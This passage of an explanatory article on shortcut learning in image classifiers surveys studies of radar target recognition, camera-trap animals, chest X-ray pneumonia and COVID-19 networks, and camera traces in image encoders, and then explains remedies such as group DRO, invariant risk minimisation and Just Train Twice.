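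Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. On whole images from familiar scenes, it did about as well as ConvNeXt-Small. With the vehicles removed, it scored 5.9 points higher than ConvNeXt-Small on MSTAR and 4.2 points higher on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the comparison only shows that it can extract more from the background when it has nothing else to use. In new scenes, it scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% with most of the background hidden, so it didn't solve the problem either. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts taught the network to represent the texture of terrain, but did not test this.

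### Other ways to make the test too easy

MSTAR is also easy for reasons unrelated to the field each vehicle stood in. Milligan (2026) points out in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, a short AAAI symposium paper, that every image is the same size and shows a single centred vehicle with little clutter, so a network never has to find the vehicle or choose between two. In preliminary experiments on ATRNet-STAR, moving or rotating the vehicles by modest amounts substantially reduced accuracy. Milligan describes the paper as work in progress, so it is better evidence of what MSTAR leaves out than of how much those omissions matter.

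The viewing angle affects accuracy more than MSTAR's standard test shows, because that test changes the angle by only 2°. Shaya trained networks on some of ATRNet-STAR's four angles and tested them on the others, keeping the total number of training images the same. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. A shortcut isn't needed to explain the drop in accuracy, since a vehicle and its shadow look different from a different height.

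A shortcut did appear when only some vehicles were missing from an angle. In one experiment, 30 types of vehicle had training images at both 15° and 60°, and the other 10 had them only at 15°. At 60°, the networks identified the 10 types correctly only 9.0% of the time. They assigned 89.5% of the pictures to one of the other 30 types, apparently because every 60° image in training had shown one of those. The angle had become a cue to the label, although neither the vehicle nor the ground had changed. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60°, the networks identified the 10 types correctly 22.4% of the time, so adding images of the other vehicles had made them less accurate. Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, but the study reports which vehicle the networks chose, not how confident they were.

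## Do other image classifiers, including today's large ones, take shortcuts?

A network can use the background as a shortcut in camera-trap pictures, much as it can use the fields in MSTAR. A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave in one place in the wild, where movement or heat triggers it. The background hardly changes between pictures, and each place has its own mix of animals, so the background is evidence of the species.

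### Animals in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much worse a classifier does when the background is new. They used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal, from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images taken on even-numbered days at ten of the camera locations. One test used images from odd-numbered days at the same ten locations, and another used images from nine new locations.

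| What the network saw | Errors at familiar locations | Errors at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping out most of the background cut the gap between the two tests from 22 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if the background caused many of the errors. But the error rate on cropped images still more than doubled from one test to the other, and shortcuts may not explain all of that increase. The cameras also differed in their flash, and some animals appeared in unfamiliar poses. The mix of species was similar in the two tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

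More training pictures from the same places improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. It was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated from a rough fit across species that a class with 500 training examples had the same error rate at familiar locations as a class with 10,000 had at new ones.

Networks that only had to find the animal, without naming it, did much better at new locations. Their score on a standard measure fell from about 77% to 71%, and the gap almost disappeared when they could use several frames from the same sequence. The background is probably a better clue to the animal's species than to its position in the image.

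A network can also fail simply because it wasn't trained on the species in the picture. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) wrote in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapses when a network is moved to another region, and blamed both new backgrounds and new species. Researchers still use the 2018 images to study such moves. For example, *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti.

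### Recognising the hospital

Classifiers of medical images can use signs of which hospital an image came from as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept X-rays from a third source, Indiana University's patient network, as an external test.

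They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained on just one hospital's X-rays had scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.750 on NIH's, so pooling the data had hardly changed how well the network recognised pneumonia at either hospital.

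The combined score was higher because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had the label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About 91.5% of all the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20.1% of the others. A classifier that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.915 - 0.201}{2} \approx 0.86.$$

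Zech and colleagues tried this on their test images and got 0.861.

A network trained to tell the two hospitals apart was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style differed between hospitals, but the network didn't need the marker. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of an image's 49 regions could each, on its own, identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

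To test whether pneumonia networks would exploit this, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
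| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new images from the same hospitals, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. It is less certain whether using it made them worse at Indiana, because the images from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals at Indiana overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the network with the lowest score.

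The network trained on all the original data from both hospitals did better at Indiana (0.815) than either network trained on one hospital's data (0.725 and 0.756), although these differences are also uncertain. A network can learn a shortcut and still benefit from the additional data.

A network trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

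### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative X-rays from an NIH collection of 112,120.

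The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from one region. These networks also did well on Spanish images but badly on the original collection. In the Spanish collection, the negative images had come from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

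To test particular cues, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another negative X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700. These single examples show that the cues could change the network's estimate, but not how much it relied on them on average.

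The researchers also considered other explanations for the poor results on outside data. The drop in performance was just as large for simpler networks. It was also just as large when networks were tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, which makes it less likely that the second collection was simply harder to classify.

They warn that even the external scores may be too high. A network can detect a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both kinds of hospital, a network can use it and still pass the external test. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't measure the share directly.

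Other groups have found similar problems. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that their networks had high accuracy on X-rays from the sources used in training and poor accuracy on X-rays from new sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful collection therefore seems to help, although this kind of test can find only the cues its designers thought of.

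According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found few, if any, models fit for clinical use, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

### Huskies, rulers and purple ink

Dietterich's insect classifier learned to rely on bubbles by accident. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an equally famous classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, using 20 hand-picked photographs. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten of the students trusted the classifier. After all 27 saw which parts of each picture it had used, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

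The same paper contains a better example of an accidental shortcut, though it involves text. A classifier separated held-out online posts about atheism from those about Christianity with 94.0% accuracy, but it scored only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. It had relied on words such as authors' names. When the researchers removed many of these words and retrained it, its score on the posts fell to 88.6% and its score on the web pages rose to 69.0%. Choosing between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the one that did worse on the web pages.

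Skin cancer classifiers provide two more popular examples. Researchers found that a commercial classifier was more likely to call a mole malignant if a doctor had marked the skin around it in purple. Another classifier reportedly associated rulers with cancer, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives good reasons to doubt both examples. Branwen points out that the marks and rulers are informative because they show that a doctor was concerned. If doctors keep marking and measuring suspicious growths, a classifier that uses these cues may be more accurate in practice.

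Such a classifier may therefore not have learned a shortcut, but it can be accurate without being useful. Zech and colleagues discuss a similar case in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube. A network that detected tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department. Similarly, a skin classifier that relies on purple ink would be little help to someone who hasn't yet seen a doctor.

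### Could a modern network still learn brightness?

Branwen thinks it very unlikely that a modern network, trained in the usual way, would learn overall brightness and reach users without anyone noticing. Some of the reasons concern how researchers prepare the images. They often standardise each image by subtracting its average pixel value $m$ and dividing by the standard deviation $s$:

$$z = \frac{p-m}{s}.$$

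In the earlier example of a tiny photograph with a background of 40 and a tank of 60, the tank's pixels become 3.39 and the others −0.29. If the whole photograph is twice as bright, $m$ and $s$ both double and the results stay the same. Standardising therefore removes the difference that the Laplacian left. But this works only if each image has its own $m$ and $s$. Many researchers subtract one fixed average from every image, which leaves dull images duller than bright ones.

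Researchers also use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. If they randomly brighten and darken the copies enough, brightness no longer predicts the label.

Branwen's other reasons concern the network and its training. The filters of a convolutional network tend to pick out edges and shapes. Most networks also start with useful features from training on ImageNet, where no single trick is likely to work across 1,000 classes and many different cameras. Finally, researchers can check which parts of an image affect the answer. Branwen cites a test in which hiding the treads in a photograph of a tank affected a standard network's answer, but hiding the sky made little difference.

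These arguments are good for brightness, but the cases above show that they are weaker for other cues. The main networks in the studies by Beery, Zech, DeGrave and their colleagues were all convolutional and pretrained on ImageNet. Beery and colleagues also randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured their images.

Branwen also argues that if the problem were serious and common, people could name many systems that became useless after deployment. This is a fair challenge, since the wildlife and X-ray studies tested research models. But the COVID-19 networks suggest that examples may be lacking partly because faulty systems never reach patients.

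### Traces of the camera

Some cues are too subtle for people to see. Image encoders are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs can use. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why encoders retain traces of how a photograph was taken or processed, such as the camera's make or the amount of JPEG compression. They suspected that these details correlate with the photograph's subject. In one large collection, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

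They measured this association with Cramér's $V$, which runs from 0, for no association between two sets of categories, to 1 for the strongest possible association. The usual formula is

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $k$ is the number of categories in the smaller set, and the sum covers every combination of categories. The expected numbers are those that would occur if the two sets were unrelated.

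In the tank story, all 100 photographs with tanks are dull and all 100 without are bright, so Cramér's $V$ is 1. If each group had five exceptions, the four combinations of tank or no tank with dull or bright would contain 95, 5, 5 and 95 photographs. The expected count with no association is 50 each, so $\chi^2 = 4 \times 45^2/50 = 162$ and $V=\sqrt{162/200}=0.9$.

$V$ between JPEG settings and image classes was only 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Even these small values are partly due to chance, because with so many classes the usual formula would give about 0.03 and 0.04 if compression and class were unrelated. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression and camera details, but the training methods also differed slightly, so this comparison is only suggestive.

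Stojnić and colleagues therefore controlled the association themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings, assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and recompressed every training image. In different versions of the data, between 0% and 100% of the images had their class's setting, and the rest had a random one. Since about 45 classes shared each setting, a classifier could use compression to narrow down the possible classes but couldn't identify the class from compression alone.

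A ResNet-50 trained on images with no link between JPEG compression and class could hardly identify the compression setting. As the link grew stronger, the network's output revealed more about the compression, and accuracy on the original test images eventually fell. But accuracy rose on test images with the same link as the training images, so a held-out test would have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

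The network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, although the researchers had not linked either one to the classes. It had apparently learned to use fine pixel-level traces in general. Information about compression kept growing clearer in the deeper layers of the network trained with a strong association, whereas it begins to fade there in an ordinary network.

### Pictures with captions

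Many widely used encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, learned from captions rather than fixed classes. Training brings the numbers for a picture close to those for its caption. To test this kind of training, Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million captioned images from the LAION collection that still carried camera data. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, which served as classes, and drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each:

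| Subset | How they chose the images | Cramér's $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Evened out the topics within each combination of camera settings | 0.166 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Stronger | Kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings | 0.396 |

They then trained encoders from scratch on each subset and measured how much the type of camera affected their accuracy at matching photographs. Each encoder has to match a photograph taken with one type of camera, such as a phone, to a photograph of the same thing taken with another type. The wrong options come either from the first photograph's type of camera or from a different one. An encoder that ignored the camera would score the same in both cases.

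Encoders trained on the stronger subset were the most easily misled and the worst at recognising objects. Those trained on the weaker subset were the best at recognising objects and tended to be the least easily misled. The pattern was the same for three network designs, but the encoders' ability to name the camera settings didn't clearly follow it. Selecting the subsets also changed their mix of topics somewhat, which may account for some of the difference in recognition.

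Encoders that learn without labels or captions, such as the DINO family, were less sensitive to camera traces but still affected by them. They learn to match altered views of the same image, and camera traces can also help with that matching.

### How much harm the traces do, and what reduces it

The effect is small for a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues measured it for a ResNet-50 and then tried two remedies. The first added more augmentation during training, by randomly changing colours, blurring images and turning some grey. The second altered the finished network's output. The researchers alternated between training one small component to predict the JPEG setting from the output and training another to make that prediction fail while changing the output as little as possible.

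| | Original | More augmentation | Adjusted output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies one of 6 JPEG settings | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Identifies one of 9 camera makers | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Recognises the object | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Effect of misleading compression | 2.7 points | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of misleading resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
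| Effect of misleading camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The last three rows compare the network's accuracy when the cue points to the right answer and when it points to wrong ones. Even in this artificial test, compression changed the original network's accuracy by less than 3 points. A network can therefore retain information about the camera without depending on it much. The two remedies together nearly eliminated the effect of compression but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points.

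The second remedy also made CLIP, SigLIP and several other released encoders less sensitive. The researchers had trained it only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. It often improved accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet, such as blurred photographs and drawings, especially for the encoders that had been most sensitive. It sometimes reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, one of the least sensitive encoders.

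Keeping the traces can also be useful. Networks trained with a strong link between compression and class were better at telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs, a task in which a network should notice fine pixel patterns.

### Texture

An older debate concerns texture, a cue that people can see. In a 2018 paper, Geirhos and others argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are "biased towards texture", and that making them rely more on shape improves their accuracy and robustness. A network with this bias might classify an image of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Researchers still disagree about how strong the bias is and how best to measure it.

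Drawings are a rough test of whether a classifier relies on texture, since they keep an object's shape but lose most of its natural texture. The ResNet-50 that Stojnić and colleagues trained on ImageNet got 78.2% right on photographs but 26.4% on a set of sketches. The low score is consistent with a reliance on texture, but sketches also lack colour and look unfamiliar in other ways. Training with more augmentation raised the sketch score to 30.0%, but this improvement is also hard to interpret, because training on grey and blurred images directly prepares a network for sketches.

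### Does scale help?

Larger networks and training sets often cope better with new conditions. BiT was trained on far more images than a standard ResNet-50 and correctly classified about twice as many of the unusual photographs in ObjectNet. Branwen cites several studies in which classifiers lost only a little accuracy on newly collected images, and those that scored higher on the original test usually scored higher on the new one too. In another comparison, an older method recognised horses by a copyright watermark, while a convolutional network relied on the horse itself. But the same network may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

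Size alone doesn't prevent shortcuts. The encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to camera traces than those trained on the smaller ImageNet, even though they had seen many more classes and images. Encoders trained on captions, as CLIP was, were among the most sensitive released models in the same study. DeGrave and colleagues found that simpler networks did no better on outside X-rays than complex ones, so using a smaller network doesn't prevent shortcuts either.

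The content of additional training data seems to matter more than the amount. More pictures from the same camera traps barely improved accuracy at new traps. Adding X-rays from a second hospital gave the pneumonia network more varied images, but it also made the hospital a cue for pneumonia, because the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed so much. When the researchers made the rates equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it had trained on.

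It is less clear how far this applies to the newest systems that answer questions about pictures. Stojnić and colleagues tested encoders, which such a system may contain, but not a complete system. Testing an encoder alone doesn't show whether a misleading trace in its output would cause a language model to answer wrongly.

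## How are shortcuts found and removed?

Held-out tests miss shortcuts, so researchers have to look for them in other ways. Removing one usually requires more than the original labels.

### Changing only the suspected cue

The most direct test changes the cue and leaves the rest of the picture alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers between two X-rays. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, applied the same idea to small networks trained to tell dogs, ships and cars apart. They put a coloured square in the corner of some of the training pictures of dogs, then added the square to test pictures of ships. As they raised the share of marked dogs in training from none to all, the networks mistook more of the marked ships for dogs. Accuracy on unmarked dogs held up until nearly every training dog had the square, so testing on unmarked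 dogs would have given little warning of the shortcut.

Real cues are often harder to add or remove. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) studied recordings in which one sound often accompanies another, such as laughter with applause. For each of five pairs, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the companion sound and another on target clips that didn't. They tested both classifiers with and without the companion sound. The score below averages accuracy on the target sound and accuracy on all other sounds, so guessing gives 0.5.

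| Target and companion | Trained with companion: tested with it / without it | Trained without companion: tested with it / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 |

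Four of the five classifiers trained with the companion did significantly worse without it. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these four had learned the shortcut. The evidence is very good for liquid but weaker for birds, because the test clips with and without wind are different recordings. Even the classifier that never had wind to rely on scored 0.083 higher on the windy clips, so those clips may be easier, which could account for about half of the 0.176 drop.

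### Heat maps and a missing patch

A test of this kind requires someone to suspect the cue first. Heat maps, also called saliency maps, can suggest one, as they did for Dietterich's insects. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, give the formula for a common kind, the class activation map:

$$M_c(x) = \phi\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c(x)\, A_k(x)\right).$$

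Each $A_k$ is a coarse grid from inside the network that shows where the network detects feature $k$ in picture $x$. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is how much that feature counts towards class $c$, and $\phi$ typically replaces negative values with zero. The map is bright where the network detects features that favour the class.

Bacha and George showed that such a map can fail to reveal a shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures that contained sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. They made a heat map for one of these mistakes with Grad-CAM, a version of the class activation map, and it mainly highlighted the sheep.

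The network made the mistake because the square was missing, but anyone who looked at that map would think the network had used the right part of the picture and misclassified it. If one of the network's features detects red squares, that feature's grid is close to zero everywhere in a picture without one, so it adds almost nothing to the map, however large its $\alpha$. A heat map of a training picture might well have revealed the square, but people usually start with the pictures a classifier gets wrong.

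Heat maps have other weaknesses. Bacha and George cite a 2018 study in which some methods produced similar maps after the network's weights were randomised. A person also has to look at the maps and notice a pattern. Bolaños and colleagues automated part of this work for sound. They found the moments in each clip that most affected the classifier's output, had six audio-language models describe them, and kept the descriptions shared by at least three models. This method identified three of the four shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound".

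### Tracing a mistake to the training pictures

The red square was in the training pictures, so Bacha and George looked for it there. For any picture, one can calculate the gradient $g$ of the loss, which shows how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the error on that picture. They compared the gradients for the test picture and each training picture:

$$S = \frac{g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert}.$$

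The result runs from $-1$ to $1$. If it is positive, a further training step on the training picture should reduce the error on the test picture, and if it is negative, the step should increase it.

In the earlier two-signal example, the gradient for a photograph is proportional to the label times the two signals. For a dull photograph of a tank, these products are 3 for brightness and 1 for the tank. For a tank in sunshine, they are $-3$ and 1. The similarity between the two gradients is therefore $(-9+1)/10 = -0.8$, with brightness contributing $-0.9$ and the tank $+0.1$. Because of the brightness signal, training on the dull photograph makes the network worse at recognising the sunny tank.

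In a real network, the inputs are pixels, so Bacha and George calculated how much a small change to each pixel of the training picture would affect $S$. For the mistaken sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the pixel map highlighted the square.

The sheep is a single example, but Bacha and George took measurements in the experiment with dogs and ships. For each share of marked dogs, they found the ten most harmful training pictures for each of five marked ships. As the share rose, more of the most important pixels fell inside the square. Five ships is a small sample, and they already knew where the square was. The method also requires the network's weights and training data, which outsiders rarely have.

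### Why the original labels are not enough

Suppose one army wants a tank detector and another wants a weather detector. Both collect the 200 photographs in the tank story, and both label the dull photographs, which all show tanks, "1" and the bright ones, which show none, "0". A training procedure that receives only these photographs and labels will behave the same way for both armies, so it can't reliably give each army the detector it wants. To do so, it needs some information that differs between the two projects.

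When new photographs are taken, randomising their order, as Dietterich advises, works even if nobody has thought of the cue. Suppose the Army takes photographs on several days, half of them dull, and draws lots to choose the half on which tanks will be present. With two days, weather and tanks are certain to match perfectly, with the tanks appearing only on the dull day or only on the bright one. With four days the chance of a perfect match is one in three, and with ten it is less than 1%. The number of days matters more than the number of photographs, since even 10,000 photographs taken over two days would show tanks in only one kind of weather.

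Randomising doesn't break links that the tanks create, such as tracks in the mud, and it requires control over how the images are collected. Doctors can't assign pneumonia to hospitals at random, but they can choose equal numbers of patients with and without it from each hospital, as Zech and colleagues did.

Augmentation, which reduced the effect of camera traces, changes the existing pictures instead. If $T$ is a random alteration, the network minimises the average loss on altered pictures with their original labels:

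$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \mathbb{E}_T\,\ell\bigl(\theta;\,T(x_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\ell$ is the loss on one picture. Someone must decide which alterations leave the right answer unchanged. Changing the brightness is safe for a tank detector but would distort information that a weather detector needs.

### Waterbirds

Researchers often use the Waterbirds dataset to compare methods for removing shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds appear against a forest.

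The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% on data with these proportions, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where it does worst) would be zero. The test set has as many birds of each kind on land as on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. To calculate the average accuracy, the researchers weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set.

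With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.0% accuracy but scored only 63.7% on its worst group. A model using only the background would have scored zero on that group, so the ResNet-50 did use the birds, but it also depended heavily on the background.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which 56 pictures hardly count. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

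$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues used gives each group a weight and increases it when the group's loss is high. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step of size 1 multiplies the weights by $e^{0.2}$ and $e^{1.2}$. After rescaling, they are about 0.27 and 0.73, so the next training step concentrates on the second group.

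Group DRO works poorly if the network memorises the training pictures, because every group's loss then approaches zero and there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues reported that it brought no improvement for such networks. This held for telling blond celebrities from dark-haired ones, where worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. But on Waterbirds, their figures show that it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

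The gain was much larger when the researchers prevented memorisation with a strong penalty on large weights, which forced the network to get some training pictures wrong. With ordinary training, these errors were concentrated in the rare groups and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Small groups are also easier to overfit, so the researchers added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The added term raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%, with an average accuracy of 93.5%.

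Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, so someone must already have identified the cue. The labels needn't be perfect. On the celebrity pictures, where the cue was gender, the researchers replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

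Group labels would not have stopped the tank detector from learning brightness, however. Group DRO needs at least a few photographs that the brightness rule gets wrong, and the Army's photographs fell into only two groups, both of which the rule gets right.

### Comparing environments

Group DRO uses labels for the cue itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposed a method that instead uses a record of where each example came from. In its hypothetical example, photographs of cows come from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. Keeping the two sets separate, rather than shuffling them together, shows that the link between cows and pasture varies while the shape of a cow stays the same. The link to pasture is therefore probably an accident of how the photographs were collected.

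Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. The practical version is

$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\Phi$ is the network's score. The number $w$ multiplies the score, so raising it makes the classifier more confident. If raising or lowering $w$ would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative isn't zero and the network receives a penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

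Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored-MNIST, with the same proportions as in the gradient starvation experiment but with the two halves of the training data as separate environments. Colour is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so a classifier that uses colour should be 90% confident in the first and 80% in the second. If it is 85% confident in both, its score is $\log(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, the two derivatives are about $-0.087$ and $0.087$, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A classifier that uses shape can be 75% confident in both environments and have no penalty. However, its ordinary loss adds up to 1.12 over the two environments, compared with 0.85 for colour, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 19 before its total loss is lower than that of this colour classifier.

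In the test environment, where colour is usually wrong, ordinary training scored 17.1% and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored 66.9%. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, so removing a known cue worked better than having the network discover it. Minimising the loss in the worse of the two training environments would not have helped, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both.

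Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs environments in which the cue's reliability differs. Splitting one collection at random doesn't create such environments, and neither would using photos from two army bases that both photographed tanks only under cloud. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the stable features in certain linear problems if there are enough varied environments. They could not prove the same for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough in the Colored-MNIST test.

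### Training twice

Labelling the group of every training picture is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to find the exceptions automatically. They train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a second network that counts those examples $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

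$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

This method relies on networks learning easy cues first. In the earlier example with 5 exceptions per 100 photographs, the classifier still got all the exceptions wrong after 100 steps. Counting each exception 19 times would give the 5 the same total weight as the 95 ordinary photographs, and brightness would no longer predict the label. But after 1,000 steps the classifier got everything right, so the error set would have been empty.

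The length of the first stage and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ therefore matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues choose both by measuring worst-group accuracy on a small validation set, a separate set of pictures used to adjust the method. They found that group labels for these pictures were essential. The method also assumes that the first network's mistakes are mostly exceptions to the shortcut. If many are mislabeled pictures, the second network will learn the wrong labels more thoroughly.

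On two image and two text tasks, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. It raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

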